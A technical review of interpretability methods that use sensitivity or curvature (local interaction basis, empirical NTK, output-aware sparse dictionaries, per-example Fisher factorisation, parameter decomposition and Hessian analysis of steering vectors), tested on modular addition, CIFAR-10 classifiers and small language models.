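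A sparse graph describes the network accurately only if the weak edges don't matter, so Bushnaq and colleagues remove them and measure the effect. To remove the edge from $j$ to $i$, they run the layer with coordinate $j$ set to zero and keep only the result for coordinate $i$. They combine this with the other coordinates' results from a normal run and pass everything through the rest of the network. Because the coordinates are centred, setting one to zero means replacing it with its mean. Removing many edges at once takes a separate run for each coordinate of the next layer that needs a different set of inputs.

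They remove the weakest edges first and use binary search to find how many must stay to reach a chosen accuracy or loss. The search takes 10 to 20 rounds, even for hundreds of thousands of edges. They run the same test on the PCA basis, and the basis that needs fewer edges has the sparser interactions.

The result depends on whether an edge's strength predicts the effect of removing it. For a product such as $\hat f_1 \hat f_2$, integrated gradients give each input half the credit, but setting either input to zero removes the whole output. Once we remove one edge, the other has no effect, yet the ranking treats them as independent. The combined activations may also be unlike anything the network normally produces, as Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge. Both bases have these problems, so a large difference between them is still informative, but the number of edges is not an exact count of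 the interactions the network uses.

To find modules, Bushnaq and colleagues also use the weakest edge that has to stay. They divide every edge strength by the strength of this edge and take the logarithm, following their argument about how connections between modules reduce degeneracy. They then use the Leiden algorithm, a standard method for finding communities in networks, to look for groups of directions that connect to each other more strongly than expected by chance. Ideally, they would measure how many directions they have to delete to disconnect one group from another, but this takes too much computation, so they treat the module search as a first attempt.

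## Tests in small networks

The example with $x^2$ and $t^2$ shows that LIB can blend two quantities that a network handles separately. To find out what LIB does in trained networks, researchers need networks whose features they already know. Bushnaq and colleagues ran LIB on five small transformers that add numbers and five small image classifiers, and compared it with PCA. LIB was better at leaving out directions that later layers ignore, but on the addition task the directions it kept were not clearly easier to interpret.

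### The answer key for modular addition

In addition modulo 113, numbers wrap around to 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 = 7. The model reads two numbers and an equals sign, and has to predict the sum. There are 113² = 12,769 possible questions. Bushnaq and colleagues trained five models, each on 30% of the questions, and all five answered the rest correctly.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, had worked out how a transformer of the same design does this. It has one layer and a residual stream of width 128. The model first turns each number $a$ into a point on a circle, which it stores as $\cos(2\pi k a/113)$ and $\sin(2\pi k a/113)$. The frequency $k$ sets how many times the numbers 0 to 112 wrap around the circle. The attention and MLP layers combine the points for $a$ and $b$ into the cosine and sine of $2\pi k(a+b)/113$. The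 last matrices then give every possible answer $c$ a score that includes

$$\cos\!\big(2\pi k(a+b-c)/113\big),$$

which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer.

A single frequency isn't enough in practice. With $k = 1$, an answer that is off by one scores 0.998, almost as high as the right answer. Nanda and colleagues' main model therefore adds up the scores from five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by one scores −2.0.

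Interventions support this account. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, the model did no better than chance, and when they removed the other 95% of frequencies instead, it did slightly better than the unmodified model. The embedding contained a sixth frequency that the later layers barely used. PCA would include such a direction if its variance were large enough, but a method that measures sensitivity should rank it low.

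Bushnaq and colleagues used this to check the directions they found. They recorded the activation along each direction for every pair of numbers and split it into waves of different frequencies. The waves are uncorrelated over the full set of pairs, so each one accounts for a definite share of the variance. For example, frequency 7 might account for 70% of the variance along a direction and frequency 31 for the other 30%. The more of the variance a single wave explained, the more interpretable they considered the direction.

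### LIB and PCA on the addition task

To look for irrelevant directions, Bushnaq and colleagues inspected the interaction graphs between the attention layer and the MLP. They took the first 25 directions in each basis for each model, and counted those that had connections from the previous layer but none to the next. They found 14 such directions out of 125 for PCA and 3 out of 125 for LIB. They counted by hand, call the measure rough and expect some false positives. (The PCA directions that they list one by one come to 15, and six of those are in the same model.)

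The low number for LIB mostly confirms that the algorithm works as intended, since one of its steps drops directions that have no effect on the next layer. The number for PCA is more informative because it suggests that trained networks leave information in the residual stream that no later layer uses, and that this information can have enough variance to appear among the top 25 principal components.

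In all five models, PCA also returned many irrelevant directions just before the final matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues give this result less weight because the problem is easily fixed by running PCA on that matrix's output instead of its input. This fix isn't available in the middle of the network.

The comparison of single-frequency directions was much closer. The table shows how many of the top ten directions in each of three layers have more than 90% of their variance explained by one wave.

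| Basis | Model 0 | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Total | Total without model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIB | 14 | 13 | 18 | 16 | 13 | 74 | 61 |
| PCA | 16 | 13 | 18 | 16 | 5 | 68 | 63 |

LIB's lead comes entirely from model 4, and Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that LIB's directions are not clearly purer than PCA's. The image classifier results support their paper's general conclusion, that LIB gives more interpretable representations of small networks, more strongly than these figures do.

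PCA may do well here because waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated on this dataset. PCA therefore separates them whenever the model stores them at right angles and with different variances. If two frequencies had nearly equal variances, PCA could return mixtures of them, while LIB could still separate them by their effects on the next layer. This might have happened in model 4. Features of text are often correlated, so we shouldn't expect PCA to do as well on a language model.

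To measure sparsity, Bushnaq and colleagues removed the weakest edges and counted how many they had to keep for 99.9% accuracy. LIB needed fewer edges than PCA across the attention layer in all five models, but across the MLP in only three. Both bases needed only a small fraction of the possible edges. In model 0, LIB needed 133 of about 16,000 across attention and 82 of about 16,000 across the MLP.

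The paper's most striking figure shows an interaction graph whose modules mostly match the model's frequencies, of which 49, 38 and 36 are the most important. Bushnaq and colleagues say they cherry-picked this model as the simplest of the five and tuned a setting of the module search for it. They found less clear modules in the other models and conclude that the search isn't reliable.

### Animals and vehicles

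The second test used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. Each classifier was a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 60 neurons. These small classifiers were weak. They labelled 46.6% to 48.4% of test images correctly, compared with 41% for logistic regression on the raw pixels and 87% for an early convolutional network, a design better suited to images. Bushnaq and colleagues expect the small classifiers to rely on simple cues such as hue and brightness instead of shapes.

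LIB gave sparser interactions than PCA between every pair of layers in all five models. In the model described in detail, 25 edges between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original. The two hidden layers have 3,600 possible edges between them.

The graph for this model also contained a chain of unusually strong edges from the pixels to the output. The directions along this chain separated animals from vehicles. Bushnaq and colleagues measured this separation with the AUROC, the probability that a score puts a random animal and a random vehicle in the right order (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The single LIB direction in the final layer scored 0.932, and the model's full output scored 0.946. PCA spread the same distinction over several directions.

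LIB probably isolates the distinction because it works backwards from the principal components of the output. If the difference between animals and vehicles is the largest source of variation in the output, LIB will tend to collect whatever contributes to it into one direction per layer. This is an advantage over PCA, but we can expect it mainly for distinctions that dominate the output.

The label "animal or vehicle" explains only 54% of the variance along the direction. The rest could be noise or reflect a second function of the direction. To find out, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced each image's activation along the direction with the average for its true group, and accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%.

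This is close to what we would expect if the change corrected the choice between animal and vehicle and did nothing else. The unmodified model gets that choice right 88.2% of the time. If its accuracy within the right group stayed the same, always having the right group would raise overall accuracy to 47.6 / 0.882 = 54.0%. The result is good evidence that the direction controls the distinction. It is weaker evidence that the direction has no other function, because the replacement also supplied the correct group where the model had it wrong, and the resulting gain in accuracy could hide a small loss. A cleaner check would use the average for the group the model had predicted and see whether accuracy fell.

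### What a symmetric task can show

Other sensitivity matrices also recover the structure of modular arithmetic. In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) trained fully connected networks with one hidden layer to do arithmetic modulo 61. They then computed the average gradient outer product with respect to the inputs, which is the average of $J^{\top}J$. In the part of the matrix that links the first number to the second, each row was approximately the row above shifted by one place. Such a matrix is circulant, and its eigenvectors are waves like those in Nanda and colleagues' transformer. Multiplication and division gave the same pattern once the numbers were suitably reordered. For addition, the square root of the full matrix had a correlation of 0.955 with $W^{\top}W$, where $W$ is the first layer's weight matrix.

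Mallinar and colleagues also showed that the average gradient outer product contains enough information to solve the task. They used a kernel machine, which predicts an answer by comparing a new input with the training examples and can't learn features of its own. They fitted the machine, computed its average gradient outer product, used the result to transform the inputs, and repeated the process. The machine fitted its training examples perfectly from the first round, but its accuracy on new sums stayed near zero for several rounds before rising quickly to 100%.

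However, random circulant matrices worked even better than the ones the machine learned, so the shifted-row pattern was sufficient and the sizes of the eigenvalues mattered little. Mallinar and colleagues also point out that the useful features in this task don't lie in a small subspace. Their results support the view that sensitivity matrices contain meaningful structure, but not that we can find it by keeping a few top eigenvectors.

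The shifted rows match a symmetry of the task. Adding 1 to the first number always adds 1 to the answer. If the network has the same symmetry, a matrix averaged over all the questions will tend to have waves as eigenvectors, whether it measures variance, sensitivity or something else. Text has no comparable symmetry, so a method could find the right features here and still fail on a language model.

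### The empirical neural tangent kernel

Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, looks for features with a matrix that compares examples. The empirical neural tangent kernel (NTK) of a network with one output $F$ and weights $W_\mu$ is

$$K(x, x') = \sum_\mu \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial W_\mu}\,\frac{\partial F(x')}{\partial W_\mu}.$$

It is large if the same small changes to the weights would affect the outputs for $x$ and $x'$ in the same way. "Empirical" means that Lin computes it after training. (The original theory uses the kernel at the start of training, and describes networks whose weights barely move.)

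The kernel is closely related to the Hessian with respect to the weights. If each row of a matrix $A$ is the gradient for one example, the kernel is $AA^{\top}$ and the Hessian of the behavioural loss is proportional to $A^{\top}A$. The two have the same nonzero eigenvalues, up to a constant factor, but different eigenvectors. The Hessian's eigenvectors have one entry per weight, whereas the kernel's have one per example. We can therefore correlate a kernel eigenvector with a known feature across the dataset, but we can't add it to an activation as we could a LIB direction.

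For a single weight matrix that multiplies the activations $f$, each gradient is a Jacobian entry times an activation, so the kernel factorises:

$$K(x,x') = \big(J(x)\cdot J(x')\big)\,\big(f(x)\cdot f(x')\big).$$

The interaction basis also uses these two quantities, but it averages them separately, which discards information about which activations occur with which sensitivities. The kernel instead multiplies them for each pair of examples.

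Lin first tested a fully connected network that adds modulo 29. The eigenvalues dropped sharply after the first 56 and again after the next 56. The first group of eigenvectors contained nearly all the waves in the two separate inputs, with an overlap of 27.5 out of a possible 28. The second group contained nearly all the waves in their sum and difference, with an overlap of 26.5. Random vectors had an overlap of about 1.8.

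There are two reasons to discount the first of these results. One is that the first group of eigenvectors was already present before training. Lin explains that the first layer's kernel is zero unless two questions share a number, and that this and the symmetry of the task are enough to produce waves. The second group appeared only when the network began to generalise, so it is better evidence of something learned. The other reason is that the individual eigenvectors in each group were mixtures of waves, because their eigenvalues were almost equal. To separate them, Lin used an extra rotation that relies on knowing which kinds of wave to expect. Lin writes in the forum post *Finding features in neural networks with the empirical NTK* that the eigenvectors match the features "up to modest rotations", but choosing the rotation would be a large part of the problem in a network with unknown features.

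A one-layer transformer is a better test because it uses only a few frequencies, which vary between training runs and can't be predicted from symmetry. In Lin's main run, the leading eigenvectors for different weight matrices had overlaps of 3.86 to 3.97 out of 4 with waves at the two frequencies the model used. In four other runs, the overlaps ranged from 38% to 99% of the maximum and were lowest in the two least accurate models.

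Some of these successes don't depend on sensitivity. Lin shows that for the final matrix, which converts the residual stream into scores, the kernel is the dot product of the two residual-stream vectors, so its eigenvectors are the patterns that PCA would give without subtracting the mean. The same is true of the MLP's output matrix, with neuron activations in place of residual-stream vectors. Part of Lin's result is therefore that PCA also finds the waves, as it did in most of Bushnaq and colleagues' models.

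Lin also compared the kernel with PCA on Gemma-3-270M, a small Google language model, using 14 grammatical features such as "the next word is a past-tense verb". In three repeats with different text samples, the best kernel eigenvector identified the feature more accurately than the best principal component in 36 of 41 comparisons, usually by a few hundredths of AUROC. The kernel therefore picks up some grammar that single principal components miss, but Lin didn't intervene on these patterns to test whether the model uses them.

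### More features than dimensions

None of the networks that Bushnaq and colleagues tested needed much superposition. The transformer's residual stream has 128 dimensions, and storing the waves for a number takes only about ten directions if the model uses five frequencies. The image classifiers had 60 neurons per layer and ten classes to tell apart. LIB assumes that a basis is enough to describe each layer, which was probably close to true in both cases. The tests therefore don't show what LIB does when several hundred directions have to represent many thousands of features.

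Lin ran one experiment on a network that does use superposition. The network has to reproduce 50 input features after passing them through a hidden layer that can be as narrow as 10 numbers. When few features are active at once, the network stores more than 10 of them. LIB could return at most 10 directions for that layer. The kernel has no such limit, because its eigenvectors have one entry per example. Its eigenvalues dropped sharply after the 50th, and the top 50 eigenvectors matched the 50 features almost one to one.

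This was easier than it would be in a language model, because the network has a separate output for each feature and the kernel in this experiment had separate rows for each output. Lin also had to adjust how much each feature counted to get the close match. With the theoretically recommended adjustment, the leading eigenvectors matched mainly the most important features. The conference version of *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* omits this experiment and covers only the two addition networks and Gemma.

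## Tests in language models

Bushnaq and colleagues also ran LIB on GPT-2 small and TinyStories-1M, a model with about a million parameters trained on short, simple stories. LIB's directions were no easier to interpret than PCA's. The interactions between them were sparser in many layers, but not by enough to make the models easier to study. The reason LIB failed isn't settled. Later methods still measure parts of a model by their effect on its output but aren't restricted to a single basis, and they have found parts that are easier to describe.

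### LIB on GPT-2 small and TinyStories-1M

In the middle of GPT-2 small, a token's position in the text explains about 97% of the variance along the first four LIB directions. The first direction separates the first token from all the others. Activations along the second rise steadily with position, and those along the third and fourth rise and fall in waves. These descriptions hold over the whole range of values, but PCA finds much the same directions, so finding them isn't evidence for LIB in particular.

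The other directions were much harder to describe. For each one, Bushnaq and colleagues looked at text from both extremes and from four ranges in between. One direction had its highest values on the first token of surnames and brand names, such as "Nugent" and "Tupperware", but only some of the intermediate examples fitted this description. Another had words related to watching at one extreme but not elsewhere. Two more had no clear interpretation even at the extremes. The PCA directions looked about the same, so the second rotation, the step that uses sensitivity, didn't seem to help. Bushnaq and colleagues judged this by reading examples and didn't score the descriptions, so they could have missed a small difference.

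The interaction graph was also hard to interpret. The normalisation steps gave mostly one-to-one connections, as expected from how the method splits them. The direction for the first token affected the variance coordinate unusually strongly, which makes sense because GPT-2 gives the first token a very large activation vector. Apart from those involving position, Bushnaq and colleagues could make little sense of the connections across the attention and MLP layers.

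To measure sparsity, they removed the weakest interactions until the loss had risen by 0.1 nats, which raises perplexity by about 10%. They called this a relatively large increase and used it only to compare the two bases. In both bases, they could remove 80–95% of the interactions. LIB had a slight advantage in most MLP layers and some early attention layers, but the results were noisy. Between two sets of 768 directions, the remaining 5–20% would be about 30,000 to 118,000 interactions.

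In TinyStories-1M, LIB was sparser than PCA in every attention and MLP layer. This could be because the model is smaller, or because Bushnaq and colleagues used about 20 times as much text to compute the sensitivities. They didn't repeat the GPT-2 test with more text. They argue that even if more text let LIB remove 90% of the interactions instead of 80%, this wouldn't allow a different kind of interpretability work.

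Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that LIB is promising on small networks but doesn't achieve its goal on language models. In its forum post, Apollo Research reports no gain in sparsity on GPT-2 small and no modules or interpretable features in either language model. Bushnaq and colleagues also say that, in their subjective view, the features from sparse autoencoders are easier to interpret than LIB's. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rebuilds each activation from a few directions in a list much longer than the activation's number of dimensions.

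### Possible reasons for the failure

Bushnaq and colleagues suspect superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, gives the same reason for using sparse autoencoders instead of PCA. If GPT-2's 768-dimensional residual stream represented 7,680 features, a basis would have only one direction for every ten features.

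LIB could also fail without superposition, because it uses averages in which rare features barely show up. Suppose two perpendicular directions carry unrelated features. Each feature has the value 1 on 0.1% of tokens and 0 on the rest, and the later layers are equally sensitive to both directions on every token. Each feature then has a variance of about 0.001. Now add some meaningless variation along the diagonal between the two directions, with a standard deviation of only 0.01. In the coordinates of the two features, the covariance matrix is

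$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.00105 & 0.00005 \\ 0.00005 & 0.00105 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvectors are the diagonals $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, with eigenvalues 0.0011 and 0.0010. Because the sensitivity is the same in every direction, LIB returns the diagonals too. Tokens with either feature would have high values along the first diagonal. Tokens with one feature would be at the top of the second diagonal, and tokens with the other would be at the bottom. The second diagonal would then look like the GPT-2 direction with "Hawk" at one end and "cos" at the other, even though the layer has enough dimensions to give each feature its own direction.

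Sparsity would separate these features, but LIB doesn't use it. An active feature gives one large value along the original axes but two along the diagonals, so a method that minimizes the number of large values would find the original axes.

A third possible reason is that the sample was too small. For GPT-2 small, Bushnaq and colleagues averaged the Jacobian products over 500 sequences, or 512,000 tokens. A feature active on 0.1% of tokens would appear about 500 times, possibly in only a few of the texts. A feature that appears once in a million tokens would have about a 60% chance of being absent from the sample. But the sample size probably isn't the whole explanation. The principal components, computed from 51 million tokens, were no easier to interpret. The larger sample for TinyStories-1M didn't lead to interpretable directions either.

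Finally, the factorisation of the Hessian may be too inaccurate, because it underestimates the importance of features that later layers respond to only when those features are active. For a feature active on 0.1% of tokens, the estimate would be a thousand times too small. Looking only one layer ahead is a less likely cause, since the global form gave similar results on TinyStories-1M.

A commenter on the forum post suggested another problem with gradients. When an attention head puts nearly all its weight on one token, small changes to the attention scores have almost no effect, so the gradient is close to zero even if a large change would matter. Someone who replied doubted that this explained the failure, because averaging gradients along a path from a baseline gave similar results.

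Different experiments could separate these explanations. To test the effect of sample size, researchers could compute LIB for GPT-2 small on two large, separate collections of text. If the directions matched but still had no good descriptions, more data wouldn't help. To separate superposition from the effect of averaging, they could train a sparse dictionary with exactly 768 directions. If its directions were easy to describe, a basis would be enough and the averaging would be the problem. If the descriptions improved only as the dictionary grew well beyond 768 directions, superposition would be the better explanation. Researchers could test the factorisation by keeping each token's activation and Jacobian together, with the number of directions and the text unchanged. Later methods don't make these comparisons directly, but each drops at least one of LIB's assumptions.

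### Sparse dictionaries that account for the output

An ordinary sparse autoencoder encodes an activation $h$ as a long list of numbers $z$, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = D^{\top} z + b_d .$$

The rows of $D$ are the dictionary's directions. Training minimises $\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \phi \lVert z\rVert_1$, where the second term penalises large or numerous activations. The first term has the same weakness as PCA, because it penalises errors of the same size equally, regardless of how much their directions affect the model's output.

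In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) replace the first term with the KL divergence between the model's normal output and its output when it runs on $\hat h$ instead of $h$. For a small error $\delta = \hat h - h$, this is about $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\top}F\delta$, where $F$ is the Fisher information for that text. End-to-end training therefore weights errors by sensitivity, as LIB does, but uses the sensitivity for each text instead of an average over the dataset. It also allows more directions than $h$ has dimensions.

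The dictionaries each had 46,080 directions and were trained on the residual stream of GPT-2 small. The table compares three dictionaries from the middle of the model, all of which raised the model's loss by similar amounts. Training for the third also penalised changes to the activations in later layers.

| Training target | Active directions per token | Directions in use | Loss increase (nats) |
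|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 69 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Output | 28 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Output and later activations | 37 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

Training the dictionary on the model's output more than halved the number of directions needed per token. An ordinary dictionary therefore uses much of its capacity on details that have little effect on the model's predictions.

However, the output alone doesn't determine the directions. Braun and colleagues trained two dictionaries only on the output, from different random starts, and got quite different directions. These dictionaries also changed the later activations much more than ordinary ones did, so the model may have computed similar predictions in a different way. When training also penalized changes to later activations, the directions were similar across random starts and the later activations stayed closer to the originals.

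To measure interpretability, the researchers had one language model describe each direction from its five strongest examples, and another use the description to predict the direction's values on new text. Dictionaries trained on the output and later activations scored about the same as ordinary ones with a similar number of active directions, but higher at two of the three depths tested when the researchers matched the dictionaries by loss instead. The researchers drew the test examples from those with the strongest activations, so the scores don't show whether the descriptions hold at intermediate values, where the descriptions of LIB's directions failed.

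Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, keep the ordinary reconstruction target but use gradients to choose which directions are active. Their dictionary keeps the $k$ directions with the highest scores, where the score of direction $d_i$ is

$$z_i\big(1 + \beta\,\lvert d_i \cdot \nabla_h L\rvert\big)$$

and $\beta$ is 100,000. Suppose one direction has a value of 3 and a slope of 0.00001, and another has a value of 2 and a slope of 0.00005. An ordinary dictionary would prefer the first. With gradients, the first scores 6 and the second scores 12.

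In GPT-2 small, a dictionary that used the gradient to choose its active directions added slightly less loss than an ordinary dictionary with the same number of active directions. It also left fewer directions unused (34% instead of 43% with 32 active). Some of the improvement in loss might come from information that the model doesn't have when it makes the prediction, because the gradient depends on the actual next token.

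The steering results don't have that problem, because the added vector is fixed before the model sees the text. Olmo and colleagues first used the model's final matrix to predict which tokens each direction should make more likely. They then added the direction to activations in unrelated text. On average, the gradient-based directions raised the probability of the predicted tokens over five times as much as ordinary directions did, and affected other tokens less. Because the researchers predicted which tokens would change, this is better evidence that the directions are meaningful than a large effect alone would be.

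In GPT-2 small, taking account of sensitivity gave more efficient dictionaries and more effective steering, but it didn't make the directions easier to interpret. Three people judged whether each direction had a single meaning, without knowing which method had produced it. They rated the gradient-based and ordinary directions about equally, and those trained only on the output slightly lower.

### Fisher information for each example

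Averaging causes problems for the Fisher information as well. Suppose two equally common features affect the output through the directions $h_1 = (1, 0)$ and $h_2 = (0.8, 0.6)$, and each text uses only one of them. The average Fisher matrix is proportional to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(h_1h_1^{\top} + h_2h_2^{\top}\big) = \begin{pmatrix} 0.82 & 0.24 \\ 0.24 & 0.18 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its top eigenvector is proportional to $(3, 1)$, which lies halfway between the two features. However, the matrix for any single text has only one nonzero eigenvalue, whose eigenvector is the direction that the text uses.

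Matena and Raffel, in *Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization*, use this information by computing a separate Fisher matrix for each example. They approximate the matrix for example $i$ as

$$F_i \approx \sum_j W_{ij}\,h_jh_j^{\top}, \qquad W_{ij} \ge 0 .$$

The components $h_j$ are shared by all examples, and $W_{ij}$ measures how much example $i$ uses component $j$. The components don't have to be at right angles, and there can be more of them than there are dimensions. Matena and Raffel also scale every example's matrix to the same size, so that a few examples with unusually large gradients don't dominate.

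They applied the method to SmolLM2, a 360-million-parameter model, on tasks such as judging a sentence's sentiment and answering trivia questions. Their Fisher matrices are for the model's weights rather than its activations, so a component isn't a direction in the residual stream. A full Fisher matrix for the weights would be too large to work with, so they compressed the gradients with random projections.

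They report, based on human and automated evaluation, that the components match heuristics the model uses, and that their method separates several influences on one prediction better than sparse autoencoders do. Changing the weights along individual components selectively disrupted the behaviour associated with each one. A version that needs less computation, because it uses only the gradient for the model's top prediction, worked about as well when there were few possible answers, but missed influences on the less likely answers when there were more. This suggests that the full Fisher information is worth computing when the model has many plausible continuations, as it usually does in ordinary text.

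Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, apply a similar idea to gradients. They start from the degeneracy argument that if many weight changes have no effect on a model's outputs over all its data, even more should have no effect on any particular subset. For each input, they measure the distance between the model's output and its output on another randomly chosen input, and take the gradient of this distance with respect to the weights. They then learn a set of weight directions such that they can rebuild each gradient from only a few of them.

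The method worked well on small networks with known answers, including one that passed ten features through five hidden units. The evidence from a language model is much weaker. Chrisman and colleagues split one attention layer of an 8-million-parameter TinyStories model into 100 parts, with a reconstruction error of 40%. Many parts seemed to have a recognisable role, such as predicting "you" after "Thank". But they judged the roles from the examples each part affected most, and they present the result as preliminary.

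### Splitting the weights into parts

Bushnaq and Dan Braun, who both worked on LIB, have since turned to parameter decomposition, which divides a model's weights into parts instead of looking for directions in its activations. In the first version, introduced in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), the parts must add up to the original weights, each should be simple, and the model should need only a few of them for any one input. This version uses gradients to estimate which parts matter for an input and keeps a fixed number of them, as *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) instead trains a network to predict which parts the model needs, and tests the predictions by removing random amounts of the others. Its experiments used only toy models.

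Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extend the method to a complete language model. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}.$$

Part $c$ measures the activation along $v_c$ and adds a multiple of $u_c$ to the matrix's output. When the matrix's input is the residual stream, $v_c$ is a direction in the stream, which the researchers chose for its role in the computation rather than for the variance along it. A matrix can have more parts than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

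For every token, a second network gives each part an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1. The researchers then multiply the part by a number $m_c$ between $g_c$ and 1, and train the decomposition so that the model's output barely changes. They choose some of these numbers at random and others to change the output as much as possible. If a part has an importance of 0, the output must stay almost the same whether they remove the part completely, partly or not at all, in any combination with other unimportant parts.

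This test is stricter than removing all the unimportant parts together. Suppose one part adds 1 to an output and another subtracts 1. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so the simpler test would count both as unused. Removing only one changes the output, so this test counts both as important.

The decomposition of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters had about 10,000 parts in use, of which an average token needed 205. Keeping only the important parts raised the loss from 2.71 nats to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff for importance. The original model had reached that range after 8–12% of its training. The decomposition withstood only limited searches for damaging combinations of parts. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 nats after 20 search steps and over 25 nats after 160. The decomposition therefore captures much of what the model does, but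 with substantial errors.

The parts are generally easier to describe than LIB's directions. Several in the second attention layer respond to recognisable kinds of words, such as forms of "to be", or the word "it". The researchers tested this more systematically by having a language model pick out the one text in a group that didn't activate a given part. After they ignored importances below 0.1, the parts scored about as well as features from transcoders, which are sparse replacements for MLP layers. Transcoders trained only to preserve the final output scored lower than those trained to match each layer. Olmo and colleagues' raters found a similar difference, so using only the effect on the output may make features somewhat harder to interpret.

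The researchers also intervened on some of the parts. One pair seemed to direct attention towards recent tokens across several attention heads. Removing the first part of the pair greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other parts from the same matrix had little effect. This is evidence that the part does direct attention towards recent tokens. A method that treated each head as a unit would have split this behaviour across several units.

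When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available parts by a factor of eight, the number in use also stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. The number of transcoder features in use, by contrast, rose almost in proportion to the number available. The decomposition therefore depends less on an arbitrary choice of size than a transcoder does. This doesn't show that each part has a single role, and some parts seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether the activation along $v_c$ was positive or negative.

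These results fit the view that LIB's assumptions were at fault, but they don't show which assumption. Parameter decomposition allows for superposition, measures importance separately for each token and doesn't factorise the Hessian. It also decomposes parameters rather than activations and was tested on a different model, so we can't credit the improvement to any one of these differences.

### Tools that find text for any direction

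Newer tools could make it easier to look for meaning in LIB directions and other eigenvectors. In *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write text that produces a strong activation along a given direction in another model, Qwen3.6-27B. The training reward was the cosine similarity between the direction and the text's activations. Anyone can check an example by running it through Qwen3.6-27B.

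One test used directions that represented known concepts. Another language model read eight of the texts, chose among ten possible concepts, and was right 96% of the time. It was right 61% of the time when it instead read the best matches from a search of 10 million tokens. A tool that describes activations directly in words reached 93%, and the word directions from Anthropic's workspace research reached 85%.

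The main experiments by De Schamphelaere and colleagues cover activations, sparse autoencoder features, steering vectors and the directions used by small fine-tuned additions to a model. They don't include eigenvectors of the Hessian, the Fisher information or the gradient covariance, or directions from an interaction basis.

Researchers using the tool on such directions would need to try both signs of each eigenvector, because the sign is arbitrary. One test used directions that detect a theme, such as Norway or violins. With the better sign, 69% of the texts named the theme, compared with 35% across both signs. For LIB, researchers would also need to supply the vector that reads a coordinate, not the one that changes it. Random directions would be a useful control, because the tool writes text for any direction, even one without a meaning.

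A description based on strong examples could also be too narrow. When De Schamphelaere and colleagues used the generated texts to describe sparse autoencoder features, the descriptions identified only 38% of the new passages that activated a feature, compared with 71% for descriptions based on existing text. Researchers would still have to check an eigenvector's description against ordinary text with intermediate values along that eigenvector.

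## Experiments that push activations along high-curvature directions

Researchers can directly test what a direction does by pushing a model's activations along it and seeing how the output changes. Azizi and colleagues did this with the sharpest directions of an activation Hessian in three language models. The pushes usually failed to produce the intended behaviour, and the team concluded that sharp directions are noise. But a direction that is useless for steering can still carry information the model uses. Other experiments have found a few highly sensitive directions whose effects people can describe.

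### Activation steering

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour without retraining it. As the model generates text, researchers replace the activation $h$ at one layer with $h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is a steering vector and $\alpha$ sets its strength. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes a common way to compute $v$, called contrastive activation addition (CAA). Researchers collect pairs of texts, one showing the desired behaviour and one showing the opposite. They record the activation at the last token of each text, take the difference within each pair, and average these differences to get $v$. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), for example, both texts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends with the answer that matches the behaviour and the other with the answer that doesn't.

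Like PCA, CAA uses only the activations and doesn't account for what later layers do with them. A CAA vector can therefore contain a large component that has no effect on the model's output and a small one that has a strong effect. Azizi and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that CAA vectors push behaviour the wrong way on 30–50% of inputs.

### Curvature with respect to a steering vector

Azizi and colleagues propose that a small, high-curvature part of the vector causes many of these failures. For each behaviour, they chose a target token that would begin a suitable reply, such as "Great" for positive sentiment, or "Actually" for sycophancy, where the model should correct a misconception instead of agreeing with it. Their loss is the negative log-probability of the target as the first token of the reply. The steering Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of this loss with respect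 to $v$, averaged over 12 prompts. Because steering adds $\alpha v$ to the activation, this matrix is $\alpha^2$ times the activation Hessian at the steered activation.

The experiments covered four behaviours in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, at three layers each, for 36 conditions in total. They used 40 steps of Lanczos iteration, which approximates eigenvectors by repeatedly multiplying vectors by the matrix, to avoid computing the whole matrix. The 15 eigenvectors with the largest absolute eigenvalues were labelled sharp and the 15 with the smallest were labelled flat. The ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest ranged from 50 to 3,727, so sensitivity varied greatly between directions in every condition.

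Only 1–5% of the squared length of each CAA vector lay along the sharp directions. Azizi and colleagues rescaled this part to the length of the whole vector and steered with it. After steering, the target token was less likely than an opposing "anti-target" token on 53–100% of inputs, depending on the condition. They count this outcome as steering the wrong way.

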